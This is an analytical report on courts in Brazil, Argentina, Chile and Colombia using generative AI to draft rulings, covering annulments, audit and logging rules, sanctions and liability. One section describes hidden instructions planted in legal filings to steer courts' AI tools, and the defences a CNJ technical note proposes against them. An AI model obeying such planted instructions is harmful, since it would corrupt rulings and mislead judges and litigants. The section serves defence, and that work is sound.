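When a judge's use of AI leads to annulment, the parties bear most of the burden. In Esquel, the defendant would have faced a second trial because of the judge's conduct. Dal Verme held that this did not breach the rule against trying a person twice, since the first judgment was defective in an essential respect. The limits on the sentence and the videos reduced the burden on the defendant but added to the prosecution's, since it would have had to prove the case again with less evidence. The victims, one of whom attended the appeal hearing but chose not to speak, would probably have had to testify again about a burglary from November 2023.

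In the Cartagena case, the Constitutional Court criticised the circuit judge for using ChatGPT carelessly but kept the protection he had granted to a child whose family was living in extreme poverty. It extended the boy's free transport beyond therapy to all his medical appointments and required the insurer to tell clinics not to charge him. The Court could have voided the ruling and decided the tutela afresh, but the family would then have borne the consequences of the judge's carelessness.

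The Cali ruling also made it possible to decide the case without asking a child to describe sexual offences again, because the Supreme Court removed the judge without undoing the earlier hearings. However, the new judge may have to assess recorded testimony from people they have never seen in person.

The remedy should therefore depend on the defect. If only the reasons are faulty, another ruling on the same record may be enough, as in Sincelejo. Doubt about impartiality requires a different judge but not necessarily new hearings. A new trial makes sense if the error affected how the court received the evidence, or if another judge would have to hear the witnesses to assess them. Criminal courts often face that last situation, so the Esquel chamber's order was less excessive than it may seem for one defective section. Sending the judgment back to the same judge for a proper Section IV would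 have been quicker, but he would have had a strong incentive to defend his original result.

In civil cases, an appeals court can often decide the case itself instead of sending it back. Brazil's code requires the higher court to decide the merits immediately after voiding a judgment for lack of reasons, if the case is ready for decision. The parties get a reasoned ruling sooner but lose one level of review. This suits a dispute about documents, such as the landlord's contract, better than one that depends on which witness to believe.

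In small claims, the cost of an appeal may deter the losing party, so that no court applies any of the tests. A landlord whose lawyer charges more than 800 dollars has no financial reason to contest the invented precedent, and the tenant, who won, has no reason to correct it. The citation stays in a published judgment, where other clerks or their chatbots can find it and cite it as real.

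## Records, audits and control of the tools

Only someone who checks judgments without waiting for a complaint would find the invented precedent in that small claim. To make such checks systematically, a court has to know which AI tools its staff use and for which rulings.

Brazil has gone furthest in organising such checks. The CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (Resolution 615) sets the rules. It was published in the official gazette on 14 March 2025 and took effect 120 days later. Courts had twelve months from publication to bring their existing tools into line. The resolution does not bind the STF in its use of MARIA, because the STF is outside the CNJ's authority.

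### Banned, high-risk and low-risk tools

Article 10 bans tools whose results nobody can review or change. It also bans tools that assess people's personality or behaviour to support a decision by predicting crime or reoffending. Tools may not rank people by behaviour or social situation to assess whether their claims or testimony are plausible, or recognise emotions from biometric patterns. Ordinary drafting tools are not designed to do any of this, but a clerk who asks a chatbot whether someone with a witness's history is likely to be lying comes close to breaking the ban on ranking.

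For everything else, the court that develops or buys a tool must classify it as high-risk or low-risk, using a list in the annex. A tool is high-risk if it helps to weigh evidence, or to decide whether facts amount to a crime or how a rule or precedent applies to the facts of a case. Summarising documents, transcribing hearings and producing text to support a judicial act are low-risk. AI drafting is low-risk only if the judge supervises it, settles the final version and gives the instructions, especially on the merits. The prompt in the Santiago ruling left "rejecting/upholding" undecided, so it would not have met that condition.

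The same program can therefore be low-risk or high-risk, depending on what the user types. A clerk who asks it to write that an appeal is late because the deadline expired on 3 May is asking for drafting, while one who asks whether the appeal is late is asking for a legal conclusion. The court classifies the tool by its purpose, usually before anyone uses it on real cases, so it cannot know what users will ask for. The annex also counts any task that only prepares for a high-risk one as low-risk. On this reading, a summary of six witnesses' testimony is low-risk even if the judge weighs the evidence from the summary alone.

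Most of the strict duties apply only to high-risk tools. CNJ requires courts to audit these tools regularly and to record the automated sources and the degree of human supervision behind their results. Courts must also carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, a continuing study of the tool's effects on fundamental rights, and publish its conclusions. For a low-risk tool, a court only has to register a short description on Sinapses before using it, then monitor and periodically review it. A national committee can reclassify a tool on its own initiative or in response to a reasoned request. A request is probably the best way to challenge a court that has registered a general assistant as a low-risk writing aid.

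### The duties of judges and courts

Under articles 19 and 20, generative AI may only assist. The judge must guide the tool and interpret and verify its output, and remains fully responsible for the decision and the information in it. Article 32 also requires the court's software to let users examine the data behind a generated text and correct the result. This requirement is the more practical one, because being able to see the sources saves a lot of checking time.

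If a court offers no suitable tool, judges and staff may subscribe to a commercial one. They need training first, may not use it for high-risk tasks, and may not enter sealed material unless they have anonymised it or protected it by other effective means. These rules depend on self-reporting. A judge who uses such a subscription must inform the court, as must a manager whose staff use one, and the court passes the information to the national committee.

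The automatic record of generative AI use in rulings is not supposed to depend on the user's honesty. It is meant for statistics, monitoring and possible audits, but the resolution does not specify what each entry must contain. A court could comply by labeling a ruling "AI used", which would let it count such rulings but not identify which paragraphs came from the tool.

The final text is weaker on records than the version the CNJ approved in February 2025. That version required automatic operating logs for all high-risk tools, whereas the published one requires them only "whenever technically possible". The final text is stronger in another respect, since it gives representatives of the bar association, prosecutors and public defenders access to impact assessment reports.

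### Who can inspect the tools

The national committee, which has 14 full members, draws up the audit protocol, decides how often audits take place and can restrict the use of a commercial model. Members from CNJ, the courts, the judges' schools and the judges' associations can vote, while those from the bar association, the prosecution service, the public defenders and civil society may only speak. The people most likely to raise a litigant's complaint therefore need to persuade judges and court officials to act on it. The committee's monitoring is not disciplinary, but the committee can refer its findings to the body responsible.

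Lawyers have access mainly through their institutions. The bar association, prosecutors and public defenders can see audit and monitoring reports and a tool's settings. If there are signs that a tool has violated fundamental rights, they can also consult its impact assessment and petition the committee to consider an audit. Citizens can read the public catalogue of tools. However, the resolution does not expressly give litigants, who would benefit most, a right to see the internal record of AI use in their own cases.

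Courts must also tell the committee about adverse events within 72 hours of identifying them. These are incidents that harm a system's operation, data security or the court's services. An invented precedent in a signed ruling arguably harms those services, but a court could easily treat it as the judge's mistake and report nothing. In either case, the reporting duty does not require the court to tell the parties.

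### What Brazilian courts had put in place

The best evidence on compliance is CNJ's *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025), a November 2025 survey of 51 courts. Four months after the resolution took effect, 16 courts said they automatically recorded the use of generative AI in decisions. Another 13 kept no specific record, four were developing one, and 18 said the question did not apply because their AI was not generative. Just under half of the 33 courts to which it applied reported keeping the record that the resolution requires.

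The real share may be lower. Information technology staff answered for most of the courts, and they would not necessarily know what happens in a judge's office. Twelve courts said they license AI through personal accounts, free or paid, and 23 had no formal guidance on personal use. A court's automatic records would normally miss the use of those accounts. Twenty-one courts reported complete, auditable logs of their AI systems, compared with the 16 that recorded AI use in decisions, so some courts can apparently trace what a program did without linking it to a ruling.

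Registration was further behind. CNJ's *Ata n. 2429823* (2025), the minutes of the national committee's meeting on 5 December 2025, records that courts had registered 55 projects on Sinapses and that most projects were not registered there or had no registration planned. CNJ's *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025), which lists projects one by one, counted 157 in 43 courts. If the 55 are among them, about 35% were on the register. Most courts had not assessed their compliance with the resolution or were still adapting. Most projects also had no defined indicators of performance or impact, so an auditor has no standard to measure them against.

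The minutes give somewhat different percentages for record-keeping from those in the survey report, so none of these figures is exact. They also predate the March 2026 deadline for existing tools, and courts may well have caught up since. The committee was new to the work. CNJ's *Ata n. 2395889* (2025) shows it assigning members to thematic groups on 7 November. In December it discussed a replacement, "Sinapses 2.0", which already had a technical team and a budget. Courts would enter the tools they build, buy or share and how they govern them, and would update the entries continuously instead of answering a yearly survey.

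No Brazilian court appears to have published an audit of an AI drafting tool. Courts may have audited these tools internally, but litigants cannot use reports that no one outside the court has seen. The audit that CNJ is coordinating across courts in 2026 concerns climate and environmental policy.

The state court of Minas Gerais (TJMG), for example, applies the resolution through its *Portaria Conjunta nº 1834/PR/2026* (2026), from July 2026, which created a committee that approves every proposal to use, develop or buy AI. The committee can request audits, periodically reviews the tools' effects, and must ensure that their development is auditable, with complete records at each stage. This makes the committee clearly responsible for the tools. In the national survey, 24 of the 51 courts had no committee to take on that responsibility.

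The order leaves the choice of members to the court's president and does not require the committee to publish audits. Its record-keeping clause covers the development of tools, so judges have to go back to Resolution 615 for instructions on what to record about an individual ruling. The order lists nine criteria for choosing projects, starting with efficiency and speed and ending with transparency and auditability, but does not rank them. A committee that approved a tool for its speed has some reason not to look hard for its mistakes, so it would be better for another body to conduct the audits.

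### Hidden instructions as a test of incident response

CNJ has given much more specific advice about hidden instructions in filings, for which Brazilian judges have already imposed fines. The national committee prepared a technical statement in May 2026, and CNJ brought it before its full council on its own initiative. The council approved the statement, *Nota Técnica n. 2635739 de 09 de junho de 2026* (2026), on 9 June. It proposes measures but does not order them, and CNJ sent it to courts for information and possible action.

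Court software should separate the text visible on the page from any other text in the file, and treat all of it as material to analyse, never as commands. When the software finds a suspicious passage, it should withhold the passage from the model but keep it for a person to examine, with a note of the document, the page and the technical reason for withholding it.

CNJ also recommends checking what the tool produces. A filter can block sealed data, or a phrase such as "I grant the request" from a tool that should only summarise, because the court can define the forbidden content in advance. A filter is much less useful against a summary that reads neutrally but leaves out one side's best argument, so CNJ wants summaries to follow a fixed structure and to link important statements to evidence in the file.

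After an incident, the court should preserve the original document, the input and output, the versions of the model and the court's instructions, the user's identity and any alerts. Technical staff can then rerun the material under controlled conditions. Without these records, they would have only a strange summary and a clerk's memory to work from.

When a court finds hidden content in a document, its security team handles the technical side and, where appropriate, informs the judiciary's centre for cyber incidents. The CNJ also suggests that the court certify the discovery in the case file, recording the document concerned, the type of hidden content, what the system did with it, the time and the model version. The judge decides on any penalty.

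The certificate is the most valuable part for the parties, because the opponent learns that a filing may have influenced the tool and the person who filed it can respond. The explanation may be innocent. For example, a scanned document made searchable normally has an invisible layer of text behind the image, and software that reacts to any invisible text would flag it. CNJ's suggested contents for the certificate include the type of hidden content but not its wording, which is what the accused lawyer needs most. A court could quote the passage in the certificate.

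These measures protect only the systems that courts control. When a clerk pastes a petition into a private chatbot, there is no filter, no log and nobody to alert.

### What a record must hold

In the same document, CNJ warns that human review may become a mere formality if reviewers have no logs and cannot see the sources. It recommends that logs link the input, the passage used and the answer, along with the model and prompt versions, the filters and alerts, and the user. For an AI-drafted ruling, a court would also need to know what people did with the draft afterwards. Traceability, the possibility of establishing later which parts of a text came from the tool and what it was asked, requires roughly the following:

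| Entry | What it can settle later |
|---|---|
| The prompt, word for word | Whether the user asked for better wording, for grounds or for an outcome |
| The documents and passages the model received | Whether an argument was missing from the input or only from the answer |
| The model, its version and the court's standing instructions | Which other rulings may contain the same fault |
| The complete draft | Which sentences came from the tool |
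| The changes between the draft and the signed text | What the clerk and the judge corrected |
| The user, with the date and time of each step | Whom to ask, and whether a draft came before the end of the hearing |

A record of the prompt would have resolved the main uncertainty in the Esquel case. Courts need to keep the AI's draft as well, because nobody can reliably recreate it from the prompt and suppliers withdraw old models.

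A program can record edits without monitoring anyone's typing by comparing the stored draft with the signed ruling and marking the sentences they share. This works even if the clerk moved the text into a word processor. A high share of unchanged sentences does not prove carelessness, since a good draft may need few corrections. Timestamps are better evidence of it. If the tool finished an eight-page draft at 10:02 and the judge signed it at 10:04, nobody read it carefully in between.

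### Secrecy and personal data

A complete record would include things that judges may legitimately keep private. On a panel, a prompt could reveal how one member intended to vote. Chubut's highest court had similar concerns. A complete record could also threaten judges' independence within the judiciary, because a court president or inspectorate with free access to prompts could use them against a judge whose rulings it disliked. Judges who expected this would have a reason to switch to private accounts.

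Two levels of access would reduce the conflict. The parties could see a basic entry listing the tool, the date, the task and the paragraphs involved. Prompts and drafts would remain sealed until a higher court or an independent auditor had a specific reason to open them, and the system would log each opening. That requirement must be possible to meet in practice, because the sealed records would settle a case like Esquel. A leftover chatbot line or a quotation missing from its source should be enough to open them.

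Logs also create a data protection risk, because prompts can contain confidential facts and each log is another place from which they can leak. The CNJ requires courts to record AI use automatically, but it also requires contracted suppliers to build in privacy protections, including the option not to store prompts or to delete them. The two rules are compatible if the supplier deletes its copy and the court keeps its own. The resolution does not spell this out, and an administrator who switched off the history could satisfy the privacy rule but destroy the evidence.

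A court can also store less by logging only the page numbers and a hash for documents already in the case file. A hash is a short code calculated from the text that changes if anybody alters a character. The court would then have to keep only the prompt and the draft in full, under restricted access.

The resolution sets no period for keeping prompts. The chatbot's reply in the Puente Alto judgment came to light after almost twenty months, when a log kept for only 90 days would already have been deleted. In Brazil a party normally has two years after a judgment becomes final to ask a court to rescind it on narrow grounds, including a manifest violation of a legal rule. Keeping the record for those two years would be a reasonable minimum.

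### Auditing a random sample of rulings

The audits in Resolution 615 mainly test tools, including their security, reliability and bias. A tool can pass these audits even if judges sign its occasional bad drafts without reading them. Auditors have to examine signed rulings to find such cases, but they can check a random sample instead of reading every ruling.

Suppose that a share p of a court's rulings contains a serious fault, such as a false quotation or an unanswered defence. The chance that one randomly chosen ruling is sound is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all sound is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% probability of finding at least one faulty ruling, the second figure must fall to 5%, which gives

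n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The table rounds n up to a whole ruling. It uses the 75 minutes assumed earlier for a full check.

| Share of faulty rulings | Rulings to check | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 |
| 2% | 149 | 186 |
| 1% | 299 | 374 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 748 |

An auditor needs to check about as many rulings in a court that issues 20,000 a year as in one that issues 200,000. One auditor could check 149 rulings in under five weeks. If the auditor finds no faults, the court can be fairly confident that less than about 2% of its rulings are faulty, but it cannot conclude that all of them are sound.

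The formula assumes that auditors recognise every fault. If they recognise only four out of five, they need a sample of 186 rulings in a court where 2% are faulty. That sample is large enough to detect a problem but too small to measure it well. Estimating a 2% rate to within one percentage point takes about 750 rulings. To show reliably that AI-assisted rulings have a fault rate of 2% when others have 1%, auditors would need roughly 2,300 of each, and an accurate internal record of which rulings were AI-assisted.

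Auditors should draw the sample from all signed rulings, including confidential ones, not only from those recorded as using AI. Otherwise they would miss the use of private AI accounts, where checking may well be weakest. They should examine the templates for repetitive cases separately. Someone outside the offices under review should select the sample, so that no judge can prepare the files in advance.

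Courts also have to act on the faulty rulings an audit finds. The 72-hour report would, at most, inform the committee. The losing party also needs to know soon, because the time limit for appeal may have passed and the period for rescission is running. If the fault did not change the result, the court could publish a correction to stop the false citation from spreading. If it may have changed the result, notifying both parties would at least let them decide whether to act.

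The main objection to sampling is its cost, which software can reduce by looking up case numbers. Judges could also feel that auditors were grading their legal views. This concern is manageable if auditors record only faults they can verify against a source, such as a nonexistent ruling, a misquoted witness or a claim that the judgment never answers, and do not assess how the judge weighed the evidence.

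### Chile, Colombia and Argentina

Colombia relies on the person who signs a decision to declare the use of AI. The statement its guidelines require gives the parties far more information than Brazilian litigants are entitled to see, but no system generates it automatically. An auditor would therefore start from whatever judges had chosen to declare.

Chile's licence for Copilot Chat could be a source of records, but the judiciary has not said publicly whether it keeps the conversations. If the substitute clerk in the Santiago case had used an institutional account that stored the conversation, the court could have checked the clerk's explanation against it. The judiciary's unpublished AI policy may also provide for logs or audits.

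Argentina has no national body that oversees provincial courts the way the CNJ oversees Brazil's. The City of Buenos Aires requires staff to document every use of AI, while judges in Chubut need not document any. The provinces have no common register that would show whether the same chatbot mistake recurs in several of them.

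## Who is sanctioned when a draft goes wrong

An audit can identify a faulty ruling and the people who signed it, but another body decides whether to sanction them. The rules nearly always hold the signatory responsible. The Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut wrote in March 2026 that the judge who signs a ruling is responsible for all of its content, and Brazil's Resolution 615 has a similar rule. Some rules also hold clerks responsible if they use an AI tool. As of early December 2026, no judge in the five countries appears to have received a public penalty for an AI-drafted ruling, although the supreme courts of Colombia and Chile have both penalised lawyers for citing nonexistent sources.

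### What happened to the judges and the clerk

The Esquel judge came closest to a formal finding. In October 2025, the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel annulled a robbery conviction he had issued and referred his conduct to the province's highest court. Perfil's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the chamber wanted the court to establish how far he had breached his ethical duties. The chamber also warned that he might have broken confidentiality by including the names of parties, witnesses and experts in the text he gave the chatbot. The Poder Judicial de Chubut had adopted its binding AI directives on 1 April 2025, two months before he signed the conviction, so he could not argue that there were no rules.

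*Incident 1257*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, states that the province's highest court opened an ethics investigation. The entry may only be restating the referral, since Perfil reports that an investigation was requested, not that one began. When the Superior Tribunal reversed the annulment, it described compliance with the AI directives as a duty of office, so a judge who ignores them could in principle be disciplined. But the tribunal's orders dealt only with the appeal. No result of an ethics investigation appears to be public.

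Jornada's *El Consejo de la Magistratura archivó la denuncia contra el juez Richeri* (2026) reports that Chubut's Council of the Magistracy, which investigates complaints against the province's judges, shelved a complaint by three lawyers against the judge on 19 November 2026. They had accused him of selling litigation courses online, misusing public property, posting remarks about his superiors on social media, failing to stand aside from a case and abusing his disciplinary powers. The council found no misconduct or lesser fault. None of the charges that Jornada lists concerns the AI-drafted conviction, so the decision does not clear him on that point.

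In Santiago, the inquiry began with the substitute clerk, the person with the least authority. The chamber gave the clerk 24 hours to report on the prompt left in its ruling. El Mostrador wrote that the demand came from the chamber's president and that the court might open disciplinary proceedings. The press accounts mention no similar request to the three people who signed the ruling. A full judge normally presides over a Chilean chamber, and only one of the three signatories was a full judge, so the president who demanded the report may also have signed the ruling. The court does not appear to have announced any outcome.

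The clerk was questioned first partly because a Chilean appeals court supervises its own clerks, while the Supreme Court supervises the appeals judges. The chamber could therefore question the clerk the same day, but an inquiry into the signatories would have needed another body to act. This division of supervision does not explain why no such inquiry seems to have followed.

The clerk may deserve some of the blame, especially if the judges did not know that he used AI. But any of the signatories could have spotted the prompt in a minute. If only the clerk is penalized, judges will learn that they can safely sign drafts they have not read.

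The nine Chilean decisions in which Miranda Lozano found copied chatbot replies are also not known to have led to any disciplinary action. Some of these judges would have a fair defence against a charge of using an unauthorised chatbot. The Puente Alto judgment, for example, dates from March 2025, about seventeen months before the circular that authorised only Copilot Chat, so the judge could not have broken that rule. He could still be held accountable for signing a judgment without reading it, because judges had a duty to read what they sign long before chatbots existed.

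The oldest inquiry concerns a federal judge in Acre, Brazil, whose judgment cited precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The CNJ opened it in November 2023, and three years later no result appears to be public. The lack of a public result is weak evidence that he escaped a penalty, because under Brazil's 1979 law on the judiciary, judges receive the two lightest penalties, a warning and a censure, in private.

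### Two lawyers

In its order AC739-2026, Colombia's Supreme Court fined a lawyer over AI-generated case law for the first time, according to El Cronista. He had applied for extraordinary review, which asks a court to reopen a final judgment, and cited rulings with numbers, dates and the names of reporting judges. The court's research office could not find the rulings. When the court told him to correct the application, he sent a new version with more false citations, bringing the total to ten.

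The court rejected the application and fined him fifteen times the monthly minimum wage. It justified the amount partly by the repetition, which it considered inexcusable negligence. It held that lawyers must verify every rule and ruling they cite, keep real control over what an AI tool writes and remain personally responsible for it, but it did not object to the use of AI itself. The Constitutional Court's criteria for judges in T-323 include nearly the same duties.

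The Chilean case became public in June 2026. 24 Horas' *Corte Suprema suspende a abogada por usar citas falsas* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court's Third Chamber unanimously suspended a lawyer for one month because her appeal cited books that do not exist. A chatbot had attributed writings on consumer law to two real professors. She said the error was involuntary. The court answered that good faith requires the parties to verify what they submit, so her failure to check was enough to sanction her. Chilevisión's *Inédito fallo* quotes the court as saying that her conduct showed a "lack of professionalism".

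She was also fined 5 UTM (an inflation-indexed Chilean tax unit), or roughly 350,000 pesos, well under one month's minimum wage. Relative to local minimum wages, the Colombian fine was more than twenty times larger, although the Chilean lawyer also could not practise for a month.

One of the supposed authors, Jean Pierre Matus, is a Supreme Court justice and sat on the panel that sanctioned her. He could tell at once that the work attributed to him did not exist. But this also made him something like a witness in a case he was deciding, and another justice could easily have taken his place.

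CNN Chile's *La historia de la jueza que fue sancionada por usar inteligencia artificial* (2026), which reports the lawyer's participation, refers to him as a *jueza*, or judge, in its headline but as a lawyer in the text. Anyone counting sanctions by headline would wrongly conclude that Chile had suspended a judge for using AI.

### How the treatment compares

| Person | Fault | Latest known stage |
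|---|---|---|
| Lawyer, Colombia | Ten false references, some of them after a warning | Fine of 15 monthly minimum wages |
| Lawyer, Chile | Nonexistent legal works | One month's suspension and a fine of 5 UTM |
| Judge, Esquel | Chatbot line in a conviction | Referral in October 2025, no known result |
| Substitute clerk, Santiago | Prompt left in a ruling | Demand for a report, no known result |
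| Three signatories, Santiago | The same prompt | No known inquiry |
| Judges in the nine Chilean decisions | Chatbot replies in the text | No known inquiry |
| Judge, Acre | Invented precedents | CNJ inquiry since 2023, no known result |

On the public record, judges have been treated more leniently than lawyers. The table somewhat exaggerates the difference, because courts announce penalties on lawyers in their rulings, while disciplinary bodies may handle judges' cases privately. The faults also differ. Both lawyers cited nonexistent sources, whereas the Esquel and Santiago rulings contained leftover text, which shows carelessness but not necessarily a false statement.

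Two decisions of the civil chamber of Colombia's Supreme Court offer the fairest comparison. In November 2025 the chamber set aside the Sincelejo tribunal's order because of the two false quotations, and no penalty on the magistrates appears to have followed. A few months later it fined the lawyer. One real difference is that the lawyer, unlike the tribunal, had repeated the fault after a warning. But the tribunal had already decided the case using its false quotations, whereas a judge or opponent can still catch a false quotation in a brief before the court rules.

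Procedure explains much of the gap between sanctions for lawyers and sanctions for judges. A court that finds a false citation in a brief already has the evidence and can fine the lawyer in the same decision. When the false citation is in a judgment, the higher court's main job is to correct the judgment, and punishing the judge requires a referral, a separate body and a new case file. Somebody has to take each of these steps, and the losing party gains little from pursuing the judge once the ruling has been overturned.

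### Judicial independence

Disciplining judges calls for caution mainly because governments and court presidents can use discipline to control judges' decisions. Argentina's national judicial council, the Consejo de la Magistratura, says that, as a general principle, judges are not held responsible for the content of their rulings, because they need freedom to decide according to the law. It recognises exceptions, including misconduct in office and crimes, which the law lists as grounds for removal. The Inter-American Court's rule in *Apitz* against removing judges for overturned rulings is based on a similar concern.

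The Superior Tribunal in Chubut also relied on judicial independence, citing a provision of the province's code that protects judges from improper interference by others in the judiciary. This protection mattered in the Esquel case because the three lawyers had accused the judge of insulting his superiors, and another of their charges concerned a criminal complaint against the Superior Tribunal itself. If that court had punished him for using AI, people could reasonably have wondered whether his use of AI was the real reason.

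Judicial independence is a much weaker argument against checking whether a citation exists. The Chilean court needed to know only that the books were not real, not how the lawyer had reasoned. A disciplinary body could likewise check whether a cited ruling exists, whether it contains the quoted words and whether a chatbot's reply remains in the judge's text, without asking what the judge thought of the evidence or why one side won.

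According to Cooperativa.cl, Chile's code of judicial ethics says that unreflective use of AI can damage judges' independence, among other things, and that courts must preserve accountability. A judge who signs whatever the tool produces is not deciding independently, even if nobody has pressured him.

Selective enforcement is a harder problem. If one in 200 rulings contained a serious false statement, a judge who issued as many rulings as the average Brazilian judge did in 2019 would sign about nine faulty ones a year. Under a rule that suspended judges for a single false citation, almost everyone would be at risk, and inspectors who disliked a judge would only have to search his rulings until they found a false citation. Choosing rulings at random for review would remove most of the inspectors' power to target particular judges.

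Penalties should also rise in steps, as they did for the Colombian lawyer, who had a chance to correct his filing before he was fined. A judge who makes one mistake and corrects it might need only training or a private warning, while one who keeps signing rulings that cite invented precedents should face suspension. Punishing a first error harshly would also give judges and clerks who already keep quiet about AI more reason to do so, and punishing only visible traces of AI use would mostly teach people to delete them.

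### Compensation from the state

Someone harmed by a bad ruling may care more about compensation than about whether the judge is disciplined. Under the American Convention on Human Rights, people convicted by a final judgment through a miscarriage of justice have a right to compensation, and national laws have their own compensation rules. Chile's constitutional right covers only criminal cases, and the Supreme Court must first declare the decision unjustifiably erroneous or arbitrary. The Puente Alto debtor could not claim it because his case was civil.

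Colombia's 1996 law on the administration of justice is broader and covers civil rulings. To claim for judicial error, a person must have used the available appeals, and the faulty ruling must be final. This excludes most people who get the ruling set aside, such as the Sincelejo creditor. The law also covers defective functioning of the courts, which might include delay or a clerk's mistaken upload of a draft conviction. If the state has to pay because an official acted with intent or gross negligence, it must then seek the money from that official. Signing an unread draft could plausibly count as gross negligence.

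Nobody appears to have won compensation for an AI-drafted ruling in any of the five countries, and no pending claim seems to be public. Even if a leftover prompt in the judgment showed that AI was used, proving a loss would be difficult. For example, a debtor who owed the money anyway loses very little when a chatbot writes the reasons.

### Criminal offences by judges

Article 269 of Argentina's Criminal Code punishes a judge who cites false facts or rulings as grounds for a decision, wording that fits hallucinated precedents well. The penalty includes permanent disqualification from public office and, if the decision is a criminal conviction, three to fifteen years in prison. Lawyers generally read the offence as requiring the judge to know that the citation is false, so a judge who trusted a chatbot would not commit it, however careless he was.

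Chile's Criminal Code goes further by also punishing judges who issue a manifestly unjust judgment through inexcusable negligence or ignorance. An appeals court must first allow the accusation to proceed. The outcome has to be unjust, so an invented citation in a judgment that reached the right result would not be enough. No prosecutor in the region appears to have charged a judge over an AI draft. Prison would be excessive in most of the known cases, and these offences are better kept for judges who knowingly sign false grounds.

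### Breaches of data protection

The duty to protect case data is easier to enforce than the duty to reason independently. A log or prompt can show that someone uploaded names or medical records, so the disciplinary body does not have to assess the judgment. The Esquel chamber raised data protection in its referral, and the Superior Tribunal agreed that anonymisation is a duty of office, but no public finding followed.

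Spain has taken a similar case further. apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a provincial court judge uploaded an entire case file to ChatGPT to draft a judgment and left his questions in the text. The official leading the disciplinary case proposed fifteen days' suspension and a fine of 501 euros. The prosecution service wanted the case closed because it saw no disciplinary offence. As of 16 May 2026, the judicial council's disciplinary commission had not yet chosen between them.

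Data protection authorities are a weaker route to sanctions, at least in Brazil, where the law lets the national authority warn a public body but not fine it. Data penalties also don't address the litigant's main complaint, because a judge could anonymise a file properly and still sign a chatbot's draft without checking it.

### Claims against the supplier

No court or litigant in the five countries appears to have sued an AI supplier over a faulty judgment. A judge with a personal account could claim little from the company, because consumer terms usually include an instruction to check the output and a limit on the company's liability. OpenAI's terms have capped its liability at the greater of 100 dollars and a year's subscription fees. The litigant, who suffers the harm, has no contract with the company.

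Brazilian consumer law may offer a way around this, since it protects victims of a defective product or service even if they did not buy it. A litigant could argue that a tool that invents rulings is defective. The supplier would reply that it had warned users about errors and that a judge, whose job was to check the text, adopted it as his own. That reply is strong when one clerk has used a general chatbot carelessly, but weaker when a company promised a court a tool with verified citations and supplied false ones.

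A court that buys a tool can negotiate better terms. The contract could require the supplier to report known faults, keep old versions of the model for testing, and pay for rechecking rulings when a defect affects many of them. Suppose a fault causes one version to omit a ground of appeal from 400 summaries. At the 75 minutes assumed earlier for a full check, reviewing those rulings would take 500 hours, and the court could document and claim that loss. The supplier would have much less basis for disputing the claim if the court could show that its staff had read the drafts.
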